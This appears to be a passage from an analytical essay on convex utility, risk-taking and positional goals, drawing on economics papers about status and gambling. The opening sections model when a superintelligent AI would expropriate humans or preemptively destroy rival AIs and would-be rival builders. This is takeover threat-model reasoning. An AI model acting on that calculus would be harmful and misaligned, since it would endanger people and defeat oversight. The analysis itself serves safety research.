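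In the bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. The AI will pay if it is patient enough and ignore them if it is not. Thompson concludes that complete predation requires an impatient AI and people who have no effective sanctions and no escape.

But this reassurance depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson defends that assumption by comparative advantage, arguing that even if the AI could make zinc more cheaply, it might have better uses for its time. The model also leaves out the danger that people who keep their factories might one day build a rival AI or destroy the existing one. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and that taking everything makes the monopolist permanently safe and leaves it 2 units in each later period. Theft is then worth 28 in total, while taxation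 without risk is worth 60. If taxation leaves a constant risk of losing everything, theft becomes better once that risk exceeds about 13 percent per period.

For an agent with an exclusivity goal, what humans produce may do nothing to make up for their presence as rivals. A superintelligence with the king's goal would also attack the neighbouring AIs that Thompson counts on to protect people. Patience restrains the zinc collector but makes the official more eager to remove rivals, because small annual risks add up over a longer future.

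### Inspection, agreements and separation

The main reply to these arguments is that an agent can often get what it needs without eliminating its rivals. How well that works depends on why it objects to them.

| The agent's concern | Inspection | Enforceable agreement | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fears that rivals will destroy what it values | Works if it gives enough warning | Works if punishment is credible | Works if distance prevents attack |
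| It wants some act never to happen | Works if it makes the act rare enough | Works under the same condition | Usually fails |
| It wants to be the only power | Fails | Works only if rivals give up the power itself | Works only if the goal is local |

The patron has the most options. He might be safe if the duke knew that burning the cathedral would cost him his castle. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how such a threat works between nuclear powers. If waiting is safe, a country breaks even on a first strike when the value of winning is

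(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage if the strike fails, and π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth about 12 when π is 0.9, but 910 when π is 0.1. Protecting each side's ability to retaliate therefore makes both less tempted to attack.

The paper argues that this protection would be missing in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any task. If the leader builds one that serves its interests, the leader dominates the follower completely, and if the leader loses control, both are ruined. Waiting can't make the follower safe, so the follower has more reason to act early.

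*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a different threat, in which states promise to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence. This could slow everyone down and prevent a race, but it probably wouldn't stop progress permanently, since algorithms and hardware would keep improving. It would also become dangerous if projects were so well protected that only missiles could stop them, because a threat to bomb a data centre is harder to tolerate than a threat to sabotage it.

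Distance and defences can also make the patron less likely to fight. In Hirshleifer's standard contest, peace is never stable, because the smallest force wins everything against an unarmed opponent. In his alternative, peace can be stable. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither side gains by arming if the other does not, and each expects to receive 50. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts with places of refuge, poor information and victors who tire. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) notes that defence has dominated for long periods, including in medieval Europe and the First World War.

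*Space settlement and the time of perils* extends the point to other planets, where long journeys would make war difficult and probably pointless, "just as it once was between Europe and the Americas." The comparison is not very reassuring, because Europeans did cross the ocean and conquer much of the Americas. Distance protects the patron only if the difficulty of attacking grows faster than weapons improve.

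Inspection lets the official reduce p instead of n. If it cuts each of three laboratories' chance of a release from 50 percent to 1 percent, the official's chance of success rises to 97 percent. Assuming that a failed seizure leads to a release, the official would then try to seize the laboratories only if the attempt were more than 97 percent likely to work. Inspection removes most of the danger and nearly all of the official's willingness to take risks. It also leaves the laboratories' other property alone, since the official needs to control only one act.

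The standard becomes much harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. With 100,000 actors, a 90 percent chance that none of them does the act requires each to have only about a one in a million chance of doing it. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* calls the requirements for governing a galaxy extremely demanding for this reason.

The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Unilateralist's curse* suggests that well-meaning but error-prone rivals deliberate together, decide as a group or defer to others. A ban may also suit rivals who would all suffer from the act. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither remedy would satisfy the official if even one laboratory wanted a release and could hide its plans.

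Separation helps only if an official mainly cares about limiting the damage from a release. An official who wants no release anywhere has failed even if it happens on a remote island, and spreading people out creates more places to inspect. A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues only that separation could limit damage. It suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could escape a disaster elsewhere, but a disaster that spread at the speed of light would eventually catch them unless space itself were expanding. The reply makes a stronger point about the accelerating expansion of the universe, which will cut our local group of galaxies off from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years. A disaster in one region could then no longer reach every other.

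The king wants to be the only one who commands soldiers, so he can't accept a treaty in which the dukes keep their armies and promise not to use them, even if he can inspect their barracks. He could let the dukes live, and even keep their land, if they disbanded their armies for good. If he cares only about his own realm, he could also exile the dukes and let them take their soldiers abroad, but this wouldn't be enough if he wants to be the only commander anywhere. A king who only wanted twice as many soldiers as any duke would have a goal about relative standing, and could let the dukes keep some of theirs.

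## When do goals about rank, lead or share produce convexity?

A king who wants twice as many soldiers as a duke has a positional goal, one that depends on how his holdings compare with someone else's. Some positional goals make an agent's utility convex, so that it prefers to gamble, but many make utility linear or even concave. The result depends on which comparison the agent cares about and on whether its gains come out of its rival's holdings.

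### One rival

Suppose the king has r and the duke has s. The king might care about his share of the total, r/(r + s); his lead, r − s; the ratio r/s; or only whether he is ahead.

If the two divide a fixed total, then s = 1 − r, so the share is r and the lead is 2r − 1. Both are linear in r, so a king who wants the largest possible share or lead is indifferent to fair bets. The ratio, r/(1 − r), is convex. With 100 soldiers between them, going from 50 to 60 raises the king's ratio from 1 to 1.5, while going from 80 to 90 raises it from 4 to 9. If the king cares only about being ahead, his utility jumps at one half and is flat everywhere else. He gambles while he is behind, stops once he has a majority, and has no use for total control.

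The curves change if the king recruits abroad and the duke's army stays the same size. If the duke has 50 soldiers, every 50 recruits add 1 to the ratio of the king's army to the duke's, so the ratio is linear. The first 50 recruits bring the king's share of all soldiers to 50 percent, but the next 50 raise it only to 67 percent, so the share is concave.

| What the king wants | Fixed total, s = 1 − r | Duke's holding stays fixed |
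|---|---|---|
| A large share | Linear | Concave |
| A large lead | Linear | Linear |
| A high ratio | Convex | Linear |
| To be ahead | Step at r = ½ | Step at r = s |

More generally, suppose that each unit the king gains costs the duke t units. The ratio is convex whenever t is above 0. The share is concave when t is below 1, linear when t is 1, and convex when t is above 1, as happens when fighting destroys things as well as transferring them. For example, suppose the king starts with no ships and the duke with 12, and each time the king captures a ship, another of the duke's sinks. After three captures the king has 3 of the 9 ships still afloat, or a third. After six he has all of them. He would therefore prefer an even chance of six captures or none to a certain three.

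The ratio goal can make an agent accept very long odds. If the king could take everything, the ratio would grow without limit, and he would give up any guaranteed share for any chance of the whole. If the duke always keeps at least a hundredth of the total, the highest possible ratio is 99, and the king would trade an equal split for any chance above 1 in 99 of reaching it.

A milder king might value each doubling of the ratio equally. His utility is then the logarithm of r/(1 − r), which is concave below one half and convex above it. He would refuse to stake ten soldiers on a coin flip if he had 20 of the 100, but would accept if he had 80. He becomes more willing to gamble after overtaking the duke, whereas the king who only wants to be ahead becomes cautious.

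Relative goals also give an agent a reason to destroy things it can't use. If a king has 90 soldiers and a rival duke has 10, the king's ratio is 9. Recruiting five more soldiers would raise it to 9.5, but disabling five of the duke's would raise it to 18.

Luck that affects everyone equally may leave these comparisons unchanged. If a good harvest lets both armies grow by a tenth, the king's share of the soldiers and the ratio between the armies stay the same. Roussanov, in *Diversification and Its Discontents*, models investors who want to "get ahead of the Joneses" and finds that they are less averse to risks peculiar to their own investments than to risks that everybody shares, so they hold concentrated portfolios. A positional goal can make an agent eager to bet on its own company but still cautious about the economy as a whole.

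### Rank in a large population

With many rivals, an agent may care about its rank, the fraction F(w) of people whose wealth is below its own wealth w. If it cares only about rank, its utility is F(w). The slope of F(w) is the population density f(w), which measures how many people have wealth close to w. Utility is therefore convex where the density rises and concave where it falls. This is the same pattern as for the party that didn't know how many seats it needed, except that here each person's wealth is a small threshold to pass.

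Most people who care about rank presumably also care about what money buys. Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, therefore gives everyone a utility function U(w, N), where w is wealth and N is rank. Since wealth determines rank, utility can be written in terms of wealth alone:

V(w) = U(w, F(w)).

Differentiating once gives V′ = U_w + U_N f, where the subscripts mark derivatives. An extra dollar is useful in itself and also moves its owner past some neighbours. Differentiating again gives

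V″ = U_ww + 2U_wN f + U_NN f² + U_N f′.

The first term is negative if wealth has diminishing returns. The second is positive if higher rank makes wealth more useful, and the third is positive if each step up in rank matters more than the last. The fourth depends on the population as well as tastes. It is positive where the density is rising, because someone who gains a small amount then passes more people than someone who loses the same amount falls behind.

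In the simplest case U(w, N) = u(w) + λN, where λ is the weight on rank. The two middle terms vanish and

V″ = u″(w) + λf′(w).

A person with diminishing returns to wealth therefore seeks risk wherever λf′ exceeds −u″. Suppose wealth in a country runs from nothing to $200,000, with the density rising linearly to a peak at $100,000 and then falling linearly. Utility V is the natural logarithm of wealth plus 4N, so people value a rise of 17 percentile points as much as a doubling of their wealth. V is concave below $50,000, convex from $50,000 to $100,000, and concave above that.

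A man with $75,000 is richer than 28 percent of the population. If he stakes $25,000 on a coin flip, winning moves him up 22 percentile points and losing moves him down 16, so he accepts. A man with $125,000 refuses the same bet because winning would move him up 16 points and losing would move him down 22. If rank mattered a quarter as much, the convex range would disappear and nobody would take a fair bet.

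This curve has the Friedman–Savage shape, but its convex part depends on other people's wealth, so it moves when a whole country grows richer. This removes one of Markowitz's objections to a curve fixed in money. It also helps explain why gambling doesn't eliminate the middle of the wealth distribution. As people leave a crowded range of wealth, those who remain have fewer neighbours to overtake and less reason to bet. According to the abstract of the published version, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (Robson, 1992), an equilibrium distribution may have a middle class.

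The 1990 draft assumes only that utility rises with wealth and rank and has diminishing returns to wealth. Its main example is linear in rank. Later papers describe the theory differently. Ray and Robson describe utility that is concave in consumption and convex in status as the central formulation of the 1992 paper. Hopkins (2012), in a draft of *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, likewise says the 1992 paper directly assumes that utility is convex in relative wealth. Convexity in status makes risk-seeking more likely, and can cause it even where the density is flat, but the argument from rising density doesn't require that convexity.

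### Why equality leads to gambling

Suppose everyone in a society has exactly $34,000 to spend. One woman finds a fair bet with a 99.9 percent chance of winning $1 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $999. The money hardly matters, but the bet would almost certainly take her from the middle of the ranking to the top. Others have the same opportunity, so the equality can't last.

A wealth distribution is stable if nobody in it wants to take a fair bet. Robson showed that any smooth distribution close enough to equality is unstable, because its density must rise very steeply somewhere. Pyramid-shaped distributions, with fewer people at each higher level of wealth, are usually stable, and the draft suggests feudal societies as an example.

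Ray and Robson explain why a society might keep returning to equality. In their model, families choose in each generation how much to consume and how much to invest for their children. Investment has diminishing returns, so poor families catch up with rich ones. Once families are close together, a little extra consumption brings a large gain in rank, so people begin to gamble, whether utility is convex, concave or linear in status. In the long run, every family invests the same amount and starts the next generation with the same wealth, but each generation gambles with the part it consumes.

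The gambling spreads people out until no further fair bet is attractive. Let a be the lowest level of consumption that results. Over the range where people end up, utility is then a straight line:

u(c, F(c)) = u(a, 0) + α(c − a),

where c is consumption and α is the value of another dollar. To see how this works, take the people with $34,000 and suppose their utility is √c + √3 × N, with c in thousands of dollars. They end up with between $12,000 and $48,000, and rank is related to consumption by

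N = (√(c/12) − 1)².

The square root is concave, this ranking is convex, and the two cancel exactly, so these people are indifferent to small fair bets within that range. Their concern for status made them gamble in the first place, but a researcher who offered them only such bets might conclude that status had no effect on them.

A weakness of the simple version is that median consumption in the example is about $35,000, slightly above the average, whereas real distributions have an average above the median. Ray and Robson note that utility that is convex in status can produce the realistic pattern. This suggests that people may value a step up in status more near the top than near the bottom, but the evidence is indirect, since many other things make real incomes unequal.

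Increasing returns in investment can remove the incentive to gamble. If large fortunes grow at least as fast as small ones, families' wealth doesn't converge. Ray and Robson find an equilibrium without gambling in a special case where people care only about status and initial wealth is suitably spread out. In this equilibrium, every family consumes the same fraction of its wealth and keeps its rank.

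### When status makes money more useful

Rank can also affect how much a person benefits from money. A member of an exclusive club may get more from a large income than someone the club excludes. Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, assume that higher status raises the marginal utility of consumption (u_cs > 0). They also assume that people can buy status and that the supply of high positions is fixed.

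Suppose two sisters inherit $50,000 each, along with equal rights to a title that only one of them can use. If c is a sister's money in thousands of dollars, her utility is √c without the title and 2√c with it. If they don't gamble, one can buy the other's half of the title for $30,000, which leaves the buyer with the title and $20,000 and her sister with $80,000. Each then has a utility of about 8.9.

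The sisters do better if they toss a coin for the title and $80,000, with the loser getting $20,000. The winner's utility is 17.9 and the loser's is 4.5, so each sister's expected utility before the toss is 11.2. Both dislike risk in consumption when their status is fixed, but they want this lottery because money is worth more to whoever has the title. At $80,000 and $20,000, another dollar is worth the same to the winner and the loser, so the sisters have no reason to raise the stakes.

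The same reasoning applies to a population with many ranks. People gamble over income, then use their winnings to buy status and other goods. Let c be a person's consumption and s their status rank, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If utility is √(cs), consumption ends up proportional to rank, rising from zero to twice the average. The price of status also rises in proportion to rank. Becker and colleagues prove that a wide range of starting income distributions lead to the same final distribution, provided they are sufficiently more equal than the final one. If a government makes starting incomes more equal within that range, people will therefore gamble their way back to the same inequality, although the poor will start with better prospects.

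People may gamble for status even if it doesn't make consumption more useful to them. If the title added a fixed amount to its owner's utility, the sisters would still toss a coin for it, because the winner wouldn't have to give up other things to pay for it. But they would then divide the money equally. Becker and colleagues need the stronger assumption, that status makes consumption more useful, to explain why people with high status also consume more.

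### Unequal fortunes and unequal prizes

These models predict more gambling in more equal societies, but some surveys find more risk-taking where inequality is high. Hopkins (2018, *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*) tries to resolve this by separating people's starting wealth from the prizes they compete for, such as social positions or marriage partners. In this model, people spend part of their wealth on the competition and consume the rest, and whoever spends most gets the best prize.

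In equilibrium, the richest person wins the best prize, the second richest wins the second best, and so on. Let S(z) be the prize that a person with starting wealth z receives. Its slope is

S′(z) = g(z)/h(S(z)),

where g is the density of people at that level of wealth and h is the density of prizes at the corresponding level. Equality of wealth makes g large, so a little extra money takes a person past many others. Inequality of prizes makes h small, so each person passed brings a larger gain. The curvature of utility over starting wealth is

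U″(z) = U_cc + S′(z) × (U_cs − U_cc U_s/U_c).

The first term is negative, reflecting ordinary risk aversion over consumption. The bracketed expression is positive, so a steep enough prize schedule makes people seek risk even if they have diminishing returns to both consumption and prizes.

In one of the paper's examples, wealth is spread evenly between 1 and 5, which we can read as $10,000 to $50,000, and utility is c^0.4 × s^0.4, where s is the value of the prize. If prizes are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, everyone avoids risk. If they run from 0.1 to 0.9, people with less than about $24,400, the poorest 36 percent, have convex utility. Someone with $15,000 would then bet $5,000 on a coin flip.

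Spreading wealth out has the opposite effect. If wealth runs from $5,000 to $55,000 while the prizes still run from 0.1 to 0.9, only people with less than about $9,600, the poorest 9 percent, have convex utility. Hopkins reports that the convex range disappears in this case, but the paper's formula leaves this small range.

Here the poorest people gamble, whereas Robson's model and that of Becker and colleagues usually predict that people in the middle will. The 2012 draft explains the intuition with a condition called "Devil Take the Hindmost". If the worst prize is close to worthless, a small improvement can be worth an enormous amount to the person in last place, however rich they are in absolute terms. For example, a man who expects never to marry might take large risks to improve his chances, even if he can afford plenty of food.

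According to the draft, the convexity may also lie in the prizes rather than in people's tastes. Tennis tournaments pay far more for moving from second place to first than for moving from eleventh to tenth. A player can therefore compete fiercely for first place even if she has diminishing returns to money. In U(r) = v(g(r)), where g is again the conversion function, the steepness is in g. A flatter prize schedule would make the player more cautious without changing what she values.

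*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) supports this prediction in another setting. In the contests it studies, players care only about their final rank, and the organiser divides a fixed total of prize money among the ranks. A more unequal division leads to a riskier distribution of results.

Hopkins also argues that competition for status sets no fixed limit on equality, because the most equal distribution of wealth that stays free of gambling depends on the prizes. Suppose average wealth is $50,000, prizes average 0.5, and utility is √(cs). If prizes run from 0.1 to 0.9, wealth in that distribution runs from about $5,600 to $94,400. If prizes run from 0.4 to 0.6, it runs from about $33,300 to $66,700. If prizes were nearly equal, wealth could be nearly equal too without leading to gambling.

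This could explain the survey results. Countries with very unequal prizes would have more gambling, and the gambling would make their wealth more unequal. But if countries differ mainly in how unequal their starting wealth is, the correlation between inequality and risk-taking reverses, so comparing the two can't test the theory without a separate measure of the prizes.

People near the bottom may also gamble because bankruptcy lets them escape some of their losses, whereas the people in Hopkins's model suffer every loss in full. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *Outside options and risk attitude* that giving someone a fallback always makes her less averse to risk, and that a fallback could explain any observed fall in risk aversion. If a new competition makes people less averse to risk at every level of wealth, their choices between gambles would therefore look the same as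 if they had gained some form of insurance. We would need to know about the prizes and the bankruptcy rules to identify the cause.

### Who pays when someone moves up?

A gambler who rises in rank pushes other people down. Economists call this a positional externality, an effect on other people's standing that the person causing it doesn't bear. A gambler who loses rank moves others up. These effects can make gambling bad for everyone even if each gambler chooses sensibly.

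The people with $34,000 have an average rank of one half whether they gamble or not. But gambling spreads their consumption between $12,000 and $48,000, which lowers their average utility because they have diminishing returns to consumption. Before the bets, gambling is worth no more to each of them than having $33,333 would be if nobody gambled, so a ban would be worth $667 to each person. No one can get this benefit by abstaining alone, because the others would still gamble.

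Ray and Robson prove that the long-run outcome in their model is always Pareto-inefficient, which means some other arrangement would make some people better off and nobody worse off. A total ban on gambling isn't always best, because some gambling can be efficient if utility is convex in status, or if status makes wealth more useful. But the gambling people choose for themselves is still inefficient.

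In the 1990 draft, Robson concludes more narrowly that private gambling may be inefficient, and that banning it generally raises total utility if the starting distribution is efficient. But when status makes wealth more useful, a very equal distribution can be inefficient, and suitable gambles can then make everyone better off.

Becker and colleagues judge gambling much more favourably. In their market for status, lotteries produce exactly the distribution of consumption and status that a utilitarian planner would choose. To maximise total utility, the planner moves consumption between people until another dollar is worth the same to each of them. People who are free to take fair bets gamble until they meet the same condition. Since high status makes a dollar more useful, both the planner and the lotteries give more consumption to people with higher status.

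The verdicts differ because of whether people must pay for the positions they take. The assumption that status makes consumption more useful doesn't explain the difference, since Robson considers it too and gambling can still be inefficient. The sister who gets the title has to compensate the other for her half, just as buyers in the larger market pay the owners of high positions. If income alone determines rank, a lottery winner pays nothing to the people she passes. When Becker and colleagues consider this case with the same preferences, people still gamble their way to a single final distribution, but it no longer generally matches the planner's, and it may be too equal or too unequal.

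Robson's proposed remedy confirms that the missing payment causes the problem. The draft describes a tax on winnings and a matching subsidy for losses, set so that a gambler pays U_N/U_w for each unit of rank gained. This is the monetary value of rank, and also the price of status in the market that Becker and colleagues describe. With the scheme in place, nobody accepts a fair bet if the starting distribution is efficient. On small fair bets, it tends to tax poorer people and subsidise richer ones.

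Becker and colleagues show that competing to own something like diamonds can have the same result as a market that openly sells status titles, if society ranks people by how many diamonds they have. The results match exactly only if the status good is in fixed supply and has no other use. If people can make more of it, they waste labour and materials producing it just to outdo each other, although a small supply would rank them just as well.

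Differences in rank may also have benefits that these models leave out. *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (2020) considers situations where people do best by choosing different actions, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and one must reverse. If rank determines who gives way, people can avoid standoffs, so a preference for rank might evolve. The gambles waste resources because consumption has diminishing returns for survival and reproduction, but better coordination makes up for some of the loss. A ban on gambling would then reduce the waste but also make coordination worse, unless people found a less wasteful way to decide who gives way.

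## Does the convexity survive uncertainty, repeated bets and a larger world?

If agents with convex utility soon gamble away everything they own, nobody needs to ban them from gambling. Suppose an agent has utility r², where r is now its resources as a multiple of what it started with, so r can exceed 1. It starts with r = 1, and in each round it can stake everything on a 40 percent chance of doubling. The bet loses a fifth of the stake on average, but it raises expected utility from 1 to 0.4 × 2², or 1.6, so the agent accepts. If it wins, it is offered the same bet with twice the stake and accepts again.

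After ten rounds, the agent has a 0.4¹⁰ chance, or about 0.0001, of having anything left. If it does, it holds 1,024 times its starting resources and has a utility of about a million. Its expected utility has therefore risen to 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, while its expected resources have fallen to 0.11 of the starting amount.

The agent would turn down the same odds if the stakes were small enough. If it stakes a fraction f of its holdings, its expected utility is 1 − 0.4f + f², which is less than the 1 it gets from not betting whenever f is between 0 and 0.4. It would therefore refuse to bet a tenth of its holdings but would bet all of them, since that gives an expected utility of 1.6.

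### Do convex agents ruin themselves?

A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* concludes that we will almost never meet a powerful convex agent, because such agents keep playing lotteries until they have nothing. The commenter thinks a smarter agent will reach that point faster. With the 40 percent bet, the chance of surviving sixteen rounds is below one in a million.

Linear utility carries this danger too. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that a gambler who maximises expected wealth, and so has linear utility, should bet as much as the rules allow on any coin that favours him even slightly. If he can bet everything, he will almost certainly go broke in a long game. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) shows that this happens however favourable the bets are, provided they can be lost. A gambler who stakes everything each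 time and wins each bet with probability 90 percent has a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty bets. Convex utility makes an agent accept worse odds. An agent with linear utility will stake everything on doubling its resources only if the chance of winning is above one in two, while an agent with utility r² will do so at any chance above one in four.

The ruin argument also assumes a long series of all-or-nothing bets. Another commenter doubts that such bets are common, since a capable agent usually tries to protect itself, and one with many copies would find it hard to risk them all at once. If the 40 percent bet comes only once, the agent has a 40 percent chance of ending up twice as powerful.

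An agent that has won everything has no bets left to make. If it starts with half of all resources, it needs to double them only once and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If it starts with an eighth, it needs three wins in a row and succeeds 6 percent of the time. Ruin is nearly certain only for an agent that starts with very few resources or takes bets it is very unlikely to win.

It also matters who receives the losing stakes. Suppose 1,024 convex agents with equal holdings are paired off to bet everything at even odds, and the winners are paired again each round. Each agent has less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, but one of them is certain to survive and will own everything the others had. Outsiders therefore can't rely on the agents' ruin to protect them unless the bets destroy resources or the winnings go to somebody less dangerous.

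Convex utility can make an agent protect what it has. A commenter gives the example of new physics that might open up vast resources. Suppose an agent's laboratories have a 95 percent chance of discovering it, and twice as many would have a 99 percent chance. If the discovery is worth vastly more than anything the agent owns now, the agent will refuse a bet with a 40 percent chance of doubling its laboratories and a 60 percent chance of losing them all, because the bet would cut its chance of the discovery from 95 percent to about 40 percent. Its utility is therefore concave in laboratories, even though it is convex in final resources.

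### Why the Kelly rule does not make the agent cautious

In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs published a well-known rule for how gamblers can avoid ruin. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth. In an example from *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, so a gambler should bet 20 percent of his money on heads each time. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) confirms that the rule is to stake nothing if every available bet loses on average, as the 40 percent bet does.

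The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore the long-run growth rate of wealth. With probability 1, a Kelly bettor's wealth grows without limit relative to that of someone who follows an essentially different strategy. One of the essay's commenters infers that Kelly betting is best in the long run for anyone who prefers more money to less, and that a rational agent that bets repeatedly would therefore come to act as if its utility were concave.

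The inference fails because a strategy can have the higher expected utility even as its probability of doing worse approaches 1. The table compares ten rounds of betting on the 60 percent coin, starting with r = 1.

| Outcome after ten rounds | Stake 20 percent each time | Stake everything each time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having nothing | 0 | 99.4 percent |
| Median resources | 1.22 | 0 |
| Average resources | 1.48 | 6.19 |
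| Average of r² | 3.11 | 6,340 |

More rounds make the Kelly bettor more likely to be ahead, but they also widen the gap in the last row. An agent with utility r² therefore has no reason to follow the Kelly rule. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly investing but agrees with the economist Paul Samuelson that the rule maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) treats Kelly betting as one case among many, since different utility functions have different optimal bets.

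Kelly betting is not especially safe either. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets each, in which every dollar staked returned $1.14 on average. Kelly bettors started each run with $1,000 and finished with a median of $17,269. They finished with more than $100,000 in 166 runs, but made no profit in 130, and in one run they were left with $18.

A rival theory holds that agents should maximise the growth rate of their wealth. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) explains that this amounts to logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiply wealth, and to linear utility when they add to it. The paper objects that expected utility theory gives no reason to choose one utility function over another. But the growth-rate theory recommends a different goal, so it doesn't show that an agent which values r² would be cautious. If cautious agents tend to outlast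 reckless ones, we are more likely to meet cautious agents, but this doesn't change how a convex agent chooses.

The commenter is right in one special case. Suppose total resources are finite and the agent has unlimited time to bet on the 60 percent coin, in arbitrarily small stakes. A Kelly bettor then reaches any target with probability 1, much as small bets at a favourable wheel brought the roulette gambler close to certainty. Starting from a thousandth of everything, this takes about 340 rounds on average. No strategy can beat certain success, so an agent with convex utility might as well follow the Kelly rule. If it has only ten rounds, it will stake everything each time, even though this gives it just a 0.6 percent chance of owning nearly everything.

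### When the world might be very large

If resources have no known limit, the agent may be unable to compare its options. Suppose it thinks the universe might offer 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of 2 units of resources. Its expected utility is finite only if the probabilities fall quickly enough as the amounts grow.

| Probability of 2ⁿ units (n = 1, 2, 3, …) | √r | r | r² | 2^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
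| 1/2ⁿ | 2.4 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 3/4ⁿ | 1.6 | 3 | infinite | infinite |
| 7/8ⁿ | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7 | infinite |

Infinite expected utilities don't help an agent make decisions. In the first row, the agent with utility r² assigns infinite value to both a 99 percent chance and a 1 percent chance of controlling the universe, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that this may be the real problem with convex agents, and notes that linear agents have it too. The table supports both points. To keep expected utility finite, the probabilities of large worlds must fall faster for a convex agent than for a linear one, and none of the rates in the table is fast enough for the exponential agent. Even an agent that believes the universe is probably small can have infinite expected utility if it gives a small chance to a very large one.

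Under broader assumptions, even the square root has this problem. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with what it has observed. The probabilities need not be computable, but they must stay above some positive computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined.

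The proof compares two rates of growth. It lists the hypotheses in order and defines B(x) as the largest outcome that any of the first x predicts. No computable function can stay ahead of B(x) forever, but the hypotheses' probabilities can shrink only about as fast as a computable function allows. De Blanc constructs infinitely many hypotheses whose utility outgrows this decline, so that probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value for each. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge. For an agent of this kind, whether expected utility converges therefore depends on whether utility is bounded, not on whether it is concave or convex.

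Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that linear moral value has the same difficulty on more ordinary assumptions. If humanity spreads into isolated clusters, each at least as likely to found another cluster in a given period as to die out, the total number of years that all the clusters last has no finite average. The future might also be good or bad overall, so the calculation combines an infinite gain with an infinite loss and has no defined answer. Even a small probability that this model is correct would make the expected value of every option undefined, so expected value theory couldn't rank saving a child's life above doing nothing.

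### Putting a ceiling on utility

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, lists several ways out for a similar kind of agent. It could consider fewer hypotheses, use a utility function that no computer could calculate, or value something other than its own perceptions, although this last change doesn't guarantee a finite answer. The simplest repair is to bound the utility function.

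If resources are unlimited, no bounded utility function can keep getting steeper, because it would eventually pass its ceiling. But it can be convex over any finite range. Take

U(r) = r²/(K² + r²),

which never exceeds 1. It is convex up to about 0.58K and concave beyond. If everything within reach amounts to a tenth of K, the break-even probability for a certain half is 0.25, the same as for r². If everything amounts to K, the break-even probability is 0.40, and if it amounts to 10K, it is 0.97. A ceiling therefore rules out infinite sums without necessarily making the agent cautious.

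If an agent values its share of all resources instead of the amount, its utility can be convex over the whole range without causing infinite sums, because a share can't exceed 1. The commenter mentions another possible fix, giving less weight to resources in places that take a longer description to pick out, and asks whether it would work for convex agents. It would if the weights limited the total, since if the total can't exceed 1, for example, its square can't either.

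Wilkinson considers making utility concave for large gains and convex for large losses. The curve must bend sharply enough, and in Wilkinson's simplified model of the future, a square root isn't quite enough but a cube root is. One objection is that this imposes an attitude to risk on people who may not share it. Another is that it seems wrong to choose an attitude to risk by checking which gambles we happen to face. There are also independent arguments for being neutral about risk in moral value.

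Other repairs keep utility linear and change how we compare gambles. Relative Expectation Theory matches the outcomes of two gambles in order from worst to best and averages the differences. If one gamble is the other with one extra unit in every outcome, it is better by exactly 1, even when neither has a defined expected value. But the theory can't compare a gamble without a defined expected value to a certain outcome, so we can't use it to decide whether reducing the risk of extinction is worthwhile. Wilkinson proposes a further extension to handle these cases.

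Convex utility makes the comparison harder. For an agent with utility r², an extra unit of r adds 2r + 1 to utility, so if the average of r is infinite, the average benefit of the extra unit is infinite too. The theory can still rank the improved gamble above the original, but the size of the improvement isn't finite.

### A large background makes some curves nearly straight

Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the agent with utility r² can either win or lose the amount it bets. It breaks even in expected utility at a 25 percent chance of winning if it bets everything, 47.5 percent if it bets a tenth, and 49.975 percent if it bets a thousandth. An agent that would accept poor odds on its whole fortune may therefore look indifferent to risk in small bets.

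If the agent cares about things beyond its reach, even everything it could ever win may be a small part of what it values. Suppose a sculptor wants the universe to contain as many statues as possible, no matter who makes them, and values the square of the total. Other civilisations have already made W units of statues, and the resources within the sculptor's reach would make one more unit. The break-even probability for a certain half of those resources is

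(W + ¼)/(2W + 1).

The break-even probability is 0.25 when W is 0, 0.42 when W is 1, and 0.499 when W is 100. If W is probably 0 but has a 1 percent chance of being 100, the break-even probability is 0.42, because each extra statue is worth much more if many exist elsewhere.

A sculptor who values only the square of the number of statues he makes himself has utility r² whatever W is, so his break-even probability stays at 0.25. Statues elsewhere affect an agent's attitude to risk only if its utility function counts them in the same total as its own.

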